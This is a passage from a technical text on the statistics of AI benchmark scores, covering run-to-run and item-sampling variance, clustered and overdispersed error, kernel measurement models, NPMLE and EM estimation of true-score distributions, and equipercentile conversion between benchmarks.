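The binomial overstates how much scores vary between runs on the same items. Let pᵢ be the AI model's chance of getting item i right in any one run, and let p be the average of these chances. Then

p(1 − p) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p)².

The left side is the binomial variance per item. The first term on the right is the variance between runs, and the second is the variance from the choice of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction variance and data variance. Dividing either by n and taking the square root gives the corresponding standard error.

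If an AI model always solves 50 of a benchmark's 100 items and never solves the other 50, every run gives exactly 50%, so the first term is zero. The binomial standard error is still 0.05, all of it from the second term. This is correct if the analyst has chosen a true score that covers new sets of 100 items, but far too large if the true score covers only these 100. NIST researchers found the same pattern when they tested 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simple standard error was valid for generalized accuracy but gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

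Real benchmarks lie between the two extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one AI model five times on 32 combinations of coding task and simulated user. The AI model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Even if it had a 50% chance of passing each of those 16, the standard error between runs would be 6.3 points, compared with 7.9 points from the binomial.

Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error between runs is the binomial one divided by √2. On several benchmarks, the chances pᵢ roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which has most of its mass near 0 and 1. The two variance terms are equal under this distribution, which gives the factor of √2. At a true score of 60%, the standard error is then 1.5 points for 500 items and 6.3 for 30. But Wang fitted the distribution to pooled results from AI models of similar accuracy.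 Pooling makes items look less all-or-nothing than they are for any one AI model, so the variation between runs may be smaller than the rule implies.

The largest direct measurement is close to what the rule predicts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three AI models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the six combinations ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. Scores from single runs had standard deviations above 1.5 points, and the rule predicts 1.6 for a true score near 50%. The score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from the same study that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

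Standard deviations were above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the AI model should always pick the most likely next word. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) also note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that identical prompts can produce different outputs at this setting. Small differences grow in long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

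Lowering the temperature may also just move error from one term to the other. When Wang compared AI models on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between items at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same.

### Items that succeed or fail together

Items that share a passage, code base or template push the error in the opposite direction. If an AI model misreads a passage, it may get all ten questions about it wrong. For clusters of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ within the cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

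√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 50 passages of ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers within a passage, the standard error of a 60% score rises from 2.2 to 4.2 points. Repeated runs on the same item also form a cluster, so the analyst can't treat the 500 answers from ten runs on 50 items as answers to 500 different questions.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, a figure it takes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). A factor of three is extreme. For questions in groups of ten, it requires a correlation of about 0.9 within each group, so the questions would have to be near-duplicates.

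Dependence between items seems to be common. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using six statistical models of how abilities might govern the answers. Under all six, some items remained related in ways that the abilities did not explain. This contradicts the binomial's assumption of independence, but it doesn't give a single value of ρ for the formula.

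### Alternatives to the binomial

An analyst with item-level results can replace the binomial with the distribution of a sum of unequal items. On a fixed set of items, the standard error is then

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n.

Estimating the chances pᵢ requires several runs. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each item and averaging over items, with a correction for the small number of runs. Comparing the total scores of the runs instead discards information. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the within-item estimate.

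A measurement model has to cover every possible true score, however, and the chances pᵢ of one AI model describe only that AI model. One way to fill the gap is to give each item its own response curve. Qu and colleagues set the probability that AI model i solves item j to

1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)/σ)),

where θᵢ is the AI model's ability, aⱼ says how sharply the item separates strong from weak AI models, bⱼ says how easy it is, and σ is a scaling constant. They fitted such curves to the answers of 2,211 AI models on benchmarks of up to 12,032 items. Adding up the curves at a given ability gives the expected score there, and the formula above gives its standard error.

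If each AI model took the benchmark only once, that standard error is ambiguous. A 50% chance on an item could mean that every AI model of that ability succeeds half the time, or that half of them always succeed and the others never do. Scores would vary between runs only in the first case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three runs, states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

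When the error is larger than the binomial allows, the analyst can use an overdispersed version, the beta-binomial. It lets the overall chance of success vary from one repetition to the next, for example because a new prompt or grader helps or hurts on all items together. The standard error becomes

√( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ),

where ρ is now the correlation between any two items' results over repetitions. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard error at 60% from 2.2 to 5.4 points with 500 items, and from 8.9 to 10.2 with 30. Adding items can never bring it below 4.9 points. A long benchmark can therefore be much less precise than its length suggests.

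The expected overdispersion depends mainly on how answers are graded. In the safety part of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges classified 141 items under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times per combination, for 50,760 judgments in total. Disagreement between judges about particular items produced 44% of the variance. Prompt wording and temperature each produced less than 5%, but the wordings were mild paraphrases, so the figure for prompts is a lower bound. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, differences between items accounted for 43% of the variance and prompt wording for 0.5%.

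*CyclicJudge* (2026) found an even larger effect of judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that AI judges score from 1 to 10. With one answer per conversation and one judge, differences in the judges' severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score. Stronger AI models varied less from one answer to the next. If the same judge grades every model, its severity shifts all scores together and has little effect on comparisons. Comparisons suffer more when judges favour particular AI models, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only more judges, not more items, reduce the resulting error.

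Ignoring these sources of error can make error bars far too narrow. Messing simulated an evaluation with realistic variation in prompts, judges and temperatures, and computed 95% intervals in the usual way, from the spread across items. The intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many, because adding items narrowed the intervals without correcting the error in the estimate at their centre.

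### The kernel measurement model

Often only total scores are available. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues had this problem with their cognitive tests, and they considered the binomial too restrictive because it assumes equally difficult questions with independent responses. They proposed a measurement model that specifies only the shape and width of the error:

P(Y = y | γ) ∝ K((y − nγ)/h).

The latent trait γ runs from 0 to 1, and the score distribution for an n-item benchmark is centred at nγ right answers. The kernel K is a function that peaks at zero, such as the Gaussian (bell curve) or the more sharply peaked Laplace. The bandwidth h sets the width of the error. For a 30-item benchmark with γ = 0.6, a Gaussian kernel with h = 2 spreads scores around 18 right answers with a standard deviation of 2 items, or 6.7 percentage points. This is close to Wang's rule for reruns. Setting h to 2.7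 would match the binomial standard deviation.

The kernel differs from binomial error near the ends of the scale, which matters for saturated benchmarks. Binomial error narrows there, and at a true score of 95% its standard deviation on 30 items is only 1.2 items. The kernel keeps its width until the maximum score cuts it off. With γ = 1 and h = 2, the expected score is 28.7 out of 30, so γ no longer equals the true score as a proportion, and the analyst has to calculate the true score from the distribution.

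To choose K and h, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues used people who had taken the same test twice within 500 days. For each candidate measurement model, they predicted the second score from the first and compared the predicted changes in score with the real ones. They had 7,614 repeat visits for the older test and 4,051 for the newer one, both scored from 0 to 30. They selected the binomial for the older test and a Laplace kernel with h = 1.34 for the newer one, although a Gaussian kernel and the binomial did almost as well on the newer test. Since the shape of the error remained this uncertain even with thousands of pairs, we can at best estimate its width from the few dozen AI models with repeated runs on a typical benchmark.

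### Two tests of whether a measurement model is feasible

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues also devised two tests that can rule out a bad measurement model. The first needs one score per test taker:

1. Choose a measurement model, such as the binomial for 30 items.
2. Among all possible distributions of true scores, find the one that, after the measurement model has blurred it, comes closest to the observed distribution of scores.
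3. Measure the remaining gap with the relative entropy, Σ f(y) log(f(y)/q(y)), where f(y) is the observed share of test takers with score y and q(y) is the share in the best fit.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large gap in a sample of this size. If it would happen very rarely, reject the measurement model.

This test can reveal an error model that is too wide, because error can only spread scores out. Suppose 200 AI models average 18 right answers out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2. Under the binomial, the scores would have a standard deviation of at least 2.7 even if all 200 had the same true score. No distribution of true scores can reproduce the data, so the binomial fails the test. This could easily happen if all the AI models took the same items and found the same ones easy.

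But the first test can't detect an error model that assumes too little error. If the model assumes almost none, the analyst can reproduce any set of scores by treating every observed score as a true score.

The second test detects this by using two scores per test taker. It follows the same steps, but the best fit must now reproduce the shares of all pairs of scores:

q(y₁, y₂) = ∫ P(y₁ | γ) P(y₂ | γ) dG(γ),

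where G is the mixing distribution, the distribution of the trait across test takers. The formula assumes that the trait stays constant between the two tests and that the two errors are independent. If the measurement model has almost no error, it predicts that nearly everybody will get the same score twice. Pairs such as 17 and 20 then count heavily against it.

In 300 simulated datasets with a true bandwidth of 2, the first test rejected bandwidths that were much too large, and the second rejected those that were much too small. A broad range in between passed both. On data from the real cognitive tests, the binomial and the kernels that Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues selected all passed easily. A pass is therefore weak evidence about which of several reasonable measurement models is right.

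The second test is also hard to apply to long benchmarks. A 30-item benchmark has 961 possible pairs of scores, and a 500-item benchmark has 251,001. An analyst with scores from a few dozen AI models would have to group them into broad bands first.

### Why reruns miss item-sampling error

The two scores for the second test could come from two runs on the same items, but both scores would then reflect the same luck in the choice of items. In the benchmark of 100 items that an AI model either always or never solves, a hundred reruns would all give 50%. Those reruns would support a measurement model with no error, even though another 100 items from the same pool might well give 45% or 55%.

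Published error bars sometimes omit item-sampling error. Wang points out that Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals were based only on variation between runs. With about 90 tasks and a true score of 50%, Wang's rule of thumb puts the omitted error at about 3.7 points.

Extra runs do not reduce the variance from sampling items. If that variance equals the run-to-run variance, averaging ten runs of a 500-item benchmark lowers the standard error of a 60% score from 2.2 percentage points to 1.6, and infinitely many runs would lower it only to 1.5.

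Wang's main result, that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between items, applies to comparisons of two AI models on the same questions, where differences in difficulty largely cancel. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run part. A conversion between benchmarks relates scores on different questions, so differences in difficulty don't cancel in the same way, and variation between items may still matter.

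An analyst can estimate item-sampling error from existing results by dividing the items at random into two halves and scoring each AI model on both. At a true score of 60%, the scores on two 250-item halves differ with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This is twice the standard error of the full 500-item score, so halving it gives the standard error. Items from the same passage should stay in the same half, because otherwise their shared error affects both scores and cancels out of the difference. Split halves can also supply the pairs for the second feasibility test if the measurement model describes a benchmark of half the length.

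Some item-sampling error is common to all AI models. If one half of the items happens to be easier, nearly every AI model scores higher on it. The measurement models above don't capture this because they treat errors as independent between AI models, as if each had received its own sample of items. The average gap between the halves shows how large the common part is. When converting scores between two fixed sets of items, the common part counts as part of the conversion function rather than as error.

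Both halves still come from the same authors and period. To learn how a different batch of questions would change the scores, the evaluator needs a parallel item set, which means writing new items to the same specification and testing the same AI models on them. This is more expensive, and the result can be harder to interpret, since lower scores on the new items may mean that the old ones had leaked into training data.

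### Reporting the best of several settings

So far, the observed score has been the result of a single evaluation or an average. Developers and evaluators may instead try several prompts, scaffolds or reasoning settings and report the highest score. If K settings are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reported score exceeds the true score on average by

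E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where the Z's are independent draws from a standard bell curve. For four settings the first factor is 1.03, so the upward bias is about one standard error. For ten it is 1.54.

If all the settings use the same items, the relevant standard error is the one between runs. By Wang's rule, the reported score of an AI model with a true score of 60% would then average about 66.5% on a 30-item benchmark and 61.6% on a 500-item one. The bias is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others, because the highest score then usually comes from that setting. Epoch AI's practice of taking the highest score across reasoning settings therefore adds less bias if more reasoning improves performance.

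Messing estimated the effect for an evaluation in which AI judges rate texts from 1 to 5. A developer who submitted ten equally good versions and reported the best would gain 0.26 points on average. Averaging over eight prompts instead of one reduced this gain by 12%, while using three judges instead of one reduced it by 30%. Five prompts and three judges together reduced it by 46%.

Reporting the maximum also reduces the spread of the error. The best of four scores has a standard deviation of only 0.7σ, so it looks more stable than a single score despite being biased. An analyst who knows how many settings a developer tried can include both the bias and the smaller spread in the measurement model. If the number is unknown or differs between developers, rerunning the chosen setting and using only the new score is better. A rerun on the same items removes the bias from lucky runs, but the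 setting may also have scored highest because it suited those particular items, and only new items can correct for that.

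## Estimating the distribution of true scores on one benchmark

To match two benchmarks by rank, an analyst has to use the measurement model in reverse to estimate the distribution of true scores from the observed scores of many AI models. Frederic Lord, who proved the equity theorem, worked on this problem for school tests in the 1960s and listed equipercentile matching of true scores as one use for a solution.

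Let G be the mixing distribution, that is, the distribution of true scores across AI models. The expected share of AI models with y right answers out of n is then

f(y) = ∫₀¹ P(Y = y | p) dG(p),

which averages the measurement model over all true scores, weighted by how common they are. Suppose that half the AI models have a true score of 50% on a 30-item benchmark and half have 80%. Under the binomial, the first kind gets exactly 20 items right with probability 2.8% and the second with probability 3.5%, so about 3.2% of all AI models should score 20. The analyst observes the shares on the left, assumes the measurement model, and has to find G.

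### How much the scores determine

With binomial error, the shares depend on G only through its first n moments. The kth moment, m_k, is the average of pᵏ across AI models. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. On a two-item benchmark, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 right answers are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². Averaging these over AI models gives

f(0) = 1 − 2m₁ + m₂,  f(1) = 2m₁ − 2m₂,  f(2) = m₂.

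With two items, the score probabilities contain no power of p above the second, so two mixing distributions with the same first two moments, m₁ and m₂, produce the same distribution of scores. For n items, the binomial probabilities are polynomials of degree n in p, so the score distribution depends only on the first n moments.

The first n moments of the true-score distribution can all be estimated from scores on n items. An AI model with true score p gets k given items all right with probability pᵏ, and the k-th moment, m_k, is the average of pᵏ over the population. If the model got y of the n items right, it got every item right in a fraction C(y, k)/C(n, k) of the k-item sets. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) averages this fraction over the population to estimate m_k without bias. The method stops at k = n because no set can contain more than n items.

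Suppose, for example, that equal shares of AI models get 0, 1 and 2 items right on the two-item benchmark. The equations give m₁ = 1/2 and m₂ = 1/3. A uniform distribution of true scores from 0 to 1 has these moments. So does a population in which half the AI models have a true score of 0.211 and the other half 0.789. Testing more AI models wouldn't help to choose between the two, yet a true score of 0.75 is higher than three-quarters of those in the uniform population and only half of those in the other.

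A third item would not distinguish these two populations either, because their third moments are also equal. With four items, the probability of exactly two right answers is 20% in the uniform population and 16.7% in the other, but detecting that difference reliably would take roughly a thousand AI models.

Sometimes a few moments are enough to determine the distribution. Tian and colleagues consider many coins, each tossed twice. A quarter land heads twice, half land heads once and a quarter never land heads. Then m₁ = 1/2 and m₂ = 1/4, so the chance of heads has zero variance across coins and every coin must be fair. They applied the same reasoning to Norwegian records of about 8,000 dog litters. The first two moments of the chance that a puppy is male were 0.497 and 0.249, so they found no sign that the chance varies between litters.

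In *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, a 1967 report published as a journal article in 1969, Lord concluded that even scores from infinitely many test takers would not determine the true-score distribution. He thought this was tolerable for tests of ordinary length. Two distributions with the same first n moments have the same best-fitting polynomial of degree n. If both distributions are smooth and n is at least 15 or so, that polynomial should be close to each of them, so they must be close to each other. The argument depends on smoothness, which cannot be established from the scores themselves. It would fail for a population split into a few tight clusters, such as small, medium and large versions of the same AI models.

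### From exact solutions to maximum likelihood

In 1965 Lord assumed that true scores follow a four-parameter beta distribution, a flexible curve with adjustable end points. This assumption worked well on many tests, but it often worked badly when the estimated end points fell outside the possible range of scores. After trying other forms for several years, Lord decided that no four-parameter family would work in general and stopped assuming one.

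Putting the observed shares into the mixture equation and solving for G gives an unstable estimate. Measurement error smooths out sharp features of G, so undoing it magnifies chance irregularities in the observed shares. When Lord solved for G this way using a 15-item test taken by 3,135 people, the observed scores formed a fairly smooth hump, but the solution swung up and down so much that the hump would have been invisible on the same plot. Such solutions also usually include negative shares of test takers, which are impossible.

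The equations often have no valid solution. Suppose that 20% of AI models get 0 items right, 60% get 1 and 20% get 2. The equations then give m₁ = 0.5 and m₂ = 0.2, so the variance of true scores would have to be −0.05, which is impossible. If every AI model had a true score of 50%, chance alone would produce a negative variance about half the time.

The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate (NPMLE) avoids both problems by looking for the best fit among valid distributions only. It is the G that maximises

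ℓ(G) = Σ_y f̂(y) log ∫₀¹ P(Y = y | p) dG(p),

where f̂(y) is the observed share of AI models with score y. Maximising ℓ is equivalent to minimising the relative entropy between observed and fitted shares, so an analyst who has run the one-score feasibility test has already computed this estimate. For the impossible shares above, it puts every AI model at a true score of 50%, with fitted shares of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula also extends to AI models that answered different numbers of items. Each then contributes a binomial probability for its own number, as in the likelihood that *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) uses.

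The general method is older than Lord's work. *Minimax Optimality of the NPMLE for Gaussian Mixtures in Hellinger Distance* (2026) credits it to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956). Lord considered a similar method, fitting the observed shares as closely as possible without negative frequencies, but expected the result to still have many peaks. Laird (1978) showed that, under various conditions, the estimate is indeed a step function with finitely many steps, so it puts all the AI models at a limited number of separate true scores, even if the real distribution is continuous.

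*The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods* (Lindsay, 1983) explains this geometrically. Each true score p gives a list of n + 1 probabilities, one for each possible observed score. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the list is a point in n-dimensional space, and the point traces a curve as p runs from 0 to 1. A mixing distribution takes a weighted average of points on the curve, so the set of all possible shares is the curve's convex hull. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set. Some distribution with at most n + 1 true scores therefore produces the best-fitting shares.

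Lindsay's limit is often lower because an estimate never needs more points than there are distinct observed scores. With 35 AI models on a 500-item benchmark, the estimate needs at most 35 points rather than 501.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that the best-fitting shares are always unique, but many mixing distributions may produce them. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of AI models answer zero, one and two of two questions correctly. One perfect fit puts 39% of the models at a true score of 0 and 61% at 57%. Another puts 84.5% of them at 23% and 15.5% at 100%. True scores at the same rank differ between the two distributions by 31 percentage points on average. When the observed shares lie outside the convex hull, as in the example with negative variance, the estimate is often unique.

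### The EM algorithm

The usual way to compute the estimate is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It begins with a guess at the weight of each true score. For each observed score, it calculates how likely each true score is to have produced it, given the current weights. It then averages these probabilities over the AI models to get new weights. For true scores p₁, p₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, the update is

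new w_k = Σ_y f̂(y) · w_k P(y | p_k) / Σ_j w_j P(y | p_j).

This example uses the two-item benchmark with observed shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The possible true scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with equal starting weights. The last column includes the penalty discussed below.

| True score | Chance of 0 right | Chance of 1 right | Chance of 2 right | Starting weight | Weight after one step | With penalty of 0.1 |
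|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.252 |

An AI model with no right answers has a true score of 0.2 with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.688. For AI models with one and two right answers, the corresponding probabilities are 0.281 and 0.043. The new weight on 0.2 is therefore

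0.5 × 0.688 + 0.3 × 0.281 + 0.2 × 0.043 = 0.437.

The starting weights predicted shares of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The new weights predict 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25, which is closer to the data. No step can lower the likelihood. After many steps, the weights settle at 0.743, 0 and 0.257, with predicted shares of 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19. Another step would leave these weights unchanged, a property that Laird calls self-consistency.

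The remaining misfit comes from allowing only three true scores. With a fine grid of true scores from 0 to 1, more than one distribution would reproduce the observed shares exactly, and the algorithm's starting weights would affect which one it reached.

### What the uniform penalty buys and what it assumes

A distribution made of separate points is awkward for matching by rank. If half the AI models sit at exactly 0.789, they all share a range of ranks, and a tiny change in true score can cause a large jump in rank. To get a single smooth answer, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues add a term that penalises distance from the uniform distribution. Apart from a constant, they maximise

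ℓ(G) + μ ∫₀¹ log g(p) dp,

where g is the density of G and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as g approaches zero, so the estimate can't leave gaps between isolated points. The added term is also strictly concave, meaning that an average of two different densities always scores better than the average of their scores. Two different densities therefore can't both be best.

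To apply the penalty, the algorithm adds μ times the uniform distribution to the result of each ordinary EM step, then divides by 1 + μ. With μ = 0.1 and three true scores, the new weight on a true score of 0.2 is (0.437 + 0.1/3)/1.1 = 0.427. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the unique answer if μ is above zero and the measurement model varies continuously with the true score. The algorithm can be slow, so they also divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and solve the whole problem with a standard convex optimiser, which is much faster.

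The penalty biases the estimate towards the uniform distribution. In the example, the penalised weights settle at about 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20, compared with 0.743, 0 and 0.257 without the penalty. The mean true score rises from 35% to 39%, because the uniform distribution has a mean of 50%. The uniform distribution is informative about AI models on most benchmarks, although Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues regard it as a reasonable uninformative choice. With μ = 0.1, the estimated density cannot fall below 9% of the uniform density. On a saturated benchmark where every AI model has a true score above 80%, the estimate would put at least 7% of them below 80%. On four-option questions, it would put at least 2% of models below the 25% expected from guessing. An analyst can reduce this bias by choosing a smaller μ or by penalising distance from a more realistic distribution.

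Lord had used a similar remedy, choosing from the distributions consistent with the scores the one closest to a smooth reference distribution, often the uniform and sometimes a bell shape. Lord also grouped neighbouring scores to keep the estimate from following chance irregularities. Levine, Liu and Zhu (2009) penalise roughness instead of distance from a reference, so their method does not favour a uniform population. Each step of their method involves solving a differential equation, but in their simulations it did better than the popular approach of smoothing the estimate between EM steps. Stopping the algorithm early also gives a smooth result, but that result depends on the starting weights and the number of steps.

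Choosing μ requires more than one score per AI model. Many mixing distributions fit single scores equally well, so smoothing can only worsen that fit, and choosing μ by how well G predicts new single scores would lead to almost no penalty. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues therefore estimate G from each person's first score and choose the μ that makes the observed pairs of first and second scores most probable. For AI models, the pairs could again come from split halves of the benchmark.

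### How quickly the error shrinks

Researchers usually measure the error in an estimated distribution by the Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance. For true scores, this is the average gap between scores at the same rank in the real and estimated distributions. A distance of 0.05 means that the estimated true score at a given rank is off by 5 percentage points on average. These errors carry over directly into a conversion that matches ranks.

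The simplest estimate treats the observed scores as if they were true scores. With n items and M AI models, its error is of order 1/√n + 1/√M. The 1/√n term comes from measurement error, so adding more AI models doesn't shrink it. Estimating the mixing distribution can reduce this term if M is large enough to estimate the shape of the observed distribution precisely.

Tian and colleagues proved that matching the first n moments gives an error of at most π/n plus a term that grows like 3ⁿ/√M. The first term is a large improvement on 1/√n, but the second makes the guarantee useless beyond a few items, since 3ⁿ is about 200 trillion for 30 items. They also proved that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), whatever M is. This lower bound is 12.5 percentage points for 2 items, 0.8 for 30 and 0.05 for 500.

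Vinayak and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood does as well as moment matching when items are few and still works when there are more of them. They proved their result for up to about M^(2/9) items, and Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications*, extended it to about M^(1/4):

| Estimate | Number of items | Order of the error |
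|---|---|---|
| Observed scores used as true scores | Any | 1/√n + 1/√M |
| Maximum likelihood | Up to about log M | 1/n |
| Maximum likelihood | From about log M to about M^(1/4) | 1/√(n log M) |
| Best possible method | About M or more | 1/√n + 1/√M |

In the two middle rows, no other method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The last row can be explained with AI models that solve either every item or none. One item is then enough to determine an AI model's true score, so 499 more items add no information. The only remaining error is in the estimated share of each kind of AI model, and the size of that error depends only on M.

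These are worst-case results with unspecified constants, and real distributions can be much easier to estimate. Tian and colleagues tested their method on 25,156 airline flights, each with its own probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. They used at most 10 departures per flight and recovered a distribution of these probabilities that closely matched the one from the full records, which had at least 50 per flight.

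The distribution of true scores can be harder to estimate under other measurement models. According to *Adaptivity of the NPMLE to finitely discrete mixing distributions in Gaussian/Poisson mixtures* (2026), when measurement error follows a bell curve of fixed width, the worst-case error in the estimated distribution shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. If it shrank like 1/log M, where M is the number of AI models, going from 100 models to 10,000 would halve it. When the real distribution has only a few distinct true scores, the estimation error shrinks roughly like M^(−1/4) instead, and the same increase would cut it by a factor of about three.

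The distribution of observed scores is much easier to estimate than the distribution of true scores. When measurement error follows a bell curve, *Minimax Optimality of the NPMLE for Gaussian Mixtures in Hellinger Distance* proves that maximum likelihood recovers the observed-score distribution at the best possible rate. A close fit to the observed scores is therefore weak evidence that the estimated true scores are right. In one sample of 20,000 pupils, Lord found that a bell-shaped distribution of true scores and one with an extra bulge both fitted the observed scores acceptably.

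### Few AI models and many items

Lord's data came from schools, where test takers greatly outnumber items. The main samples had about 20,000 pupils each, who took tests of 20 to 50 items, and some later samples had more than 200,000 pupils. Lord also simulated eight samples of 1,000 people taking a 24-item test, all drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. Each estimate fitted its sample's scores well, but the estimated shapes differed substantially, and Lord recommended using more than 10,000 test takers.

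AI evaluations, by contrast, usually have few models and many items. Ho and colleagues' table of scores has about 35 models per benchmark, and many benchmarks have hundreds of items. The fourth root of 35 is 2.4, so the favourable results for maximum likelihood barely apply even to a three-item benchmark. For the 4,416 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the fourth root is about 8.

The table uses the earlier example of bell-shaped true scores with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. It gives the average error in the true score at a given rank, in percentage points. The first column of figures gives the error from treating observed scores as true scores in an unlimited population of AI models. The other two give the error that would remain if the analyst knew the exact true scores of a random sample of models.

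| Benchmark | Measurement error only | Sampling 35 AI models | Sampling 4,416 AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 items | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

With 500 items, the number of AI models is the main limit on accuracy. Correcting for measurement error would remove at most 0.2 points of error, while the small sample contributes ten times as much, so testing more AI models helps far more. With 30 items and 35 AI models, the number of items and the number of models limit accuracy about equally. If the sample of models is much larger, the number of items is the main limit.

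If the AI models tested are the whole population of interest, such as every frontier model released in a given year, there is no sampling error, only measurement error. Measurement error contributes more if errors are correlated across items. With the correlation of 0.01 used earlier, 500 items are about as informative as 83 independent ones, which raises the contribution of measurement error from 0.2 to 0.9 points. This is still less than the sampling error from 35 AI models.

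A short benchmark with few AI models is the hardest case, because the correction matters but the data are too thin to show the shape of G. The analyst can still estimate the spread of true scores from the first two moments:

Var(p) = (n s² − p̄(1 − p̄)) / (n − 1),

where p̄ is the mean observed score and s² is the variance of observed scores, both as proportions. In the example, observed scores on 30 items have a standard deviation of about 12.9 points, and the formula returns the correct 10 points for true scores. But with only 35 AI models, one standard error in either direction takes the estimate from about 8 to 12 points.

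## Converting scores by matching two true-score distributions

An analyst who has estimated the distribution of true scores on each of two benchmarks can apply equipercentile linking to true scores instead of observed ones. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues proved when this gives the correct conversion.

### The conversion theorem

Let F(t) be the share of AI models with a true score of t or lower on the first benchmark, and let G be the same function for the second. Suppose that, in a single population, every AI model with a true score of t on the first benchmark has a true score of c(t) on the second, where c is continuous and increasing. If the true scores have continuous distributions, then

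c(t) = G⁻¹(F(t)).

Because c is increasing, an AI model scores c(t) or lower on the second benchmark exactly when it scores t or lower on the first. The shares of models that do so are therefore equal, so G(c(t)) = F(t). Applying G⁻¹ to both sides gives c(t) = G⁻¹(F(t)).

Suppose that true scores are uniform between 0.4 and 0.8 on the first benchmark and between 0.1 and 0.9 on the second. The formula gives c(t) = 2t − 0.7. A true score of 0.6 is the median on the first benchmark and converts to 0.5, the median on the second. A true score of 0.7 is higher than three-quarters of the population's true scores on both benchmarks, so it converts to 0.7.

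The two response curves would give this same conversion function, but the analyst doesn't need to know either curve. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the latent trait changes both curves but not the ranks, so the conversion doesn't need an interval scale for ability. It is also symmetric, since F⁻¹(G(·)) reverses it. If one population underlies benchmarks A, B and C, converting from A to B and then to C gives the same answer as converting from A to C directly.

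The slope of the conversion is the ratio of the two densities:

c′(t) = f(t) / g(c(t)).

In the uniform example the densities are 2.5 and 1.25, so the slope is 2, and an error of 0.02 in a true score on the first benchmark becomes an error of 0.04 on the second. If very few AI models have true scores near c(t) on the second benchmark, g is small there and the conversion is steep. The analyst also has the least data at those scores.

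The theorem fails for distributions made of separate points. For example, if half the AI models have a true score of 0.5 on the first benchmark and half have 0.8, while on the second a third each have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, no function can convert the two values into three. Unsmoothed maximum likelihood estimates often consist of separate points, and in simulations by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, conversions without the uniform penalty did poorly. Penalising only the first distribution helped somewhat, and adding a small penalty on the second helped further.

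### What the conversion assumes

The theorem itself needs only a common population, an increasing relationship and continuous distributions. Applying it to scores from separate groups of AI models requires a longer list:

- The two benchmarks put the AI models in the same order of true scores, at least among AI models with the same covariates.
- True scores vary continuously on both benchmarks, with no clumps.
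- Among AI models with the same covariates, which benchmark an AI model took is unrelated to its rank in ability and to its scores.
- Each combination of covariates includes AI models that took each benchmark.
- Given the true score, the observed score doesn't depend on anything else, such as the developer or the error on the other benchmark.
- The analyst has the right measurement model for each benchmark.
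- The AI models are independent draws from the population.
- The estimates of F and G are accurate, which for short benchmarks depends partly on the smoothing.

Most of these assumptions can fail without any sign in the calculation. The formula produces a conversion whether or not the conversion makes sense, as it does for the SAT's verbal and mathematical scales.

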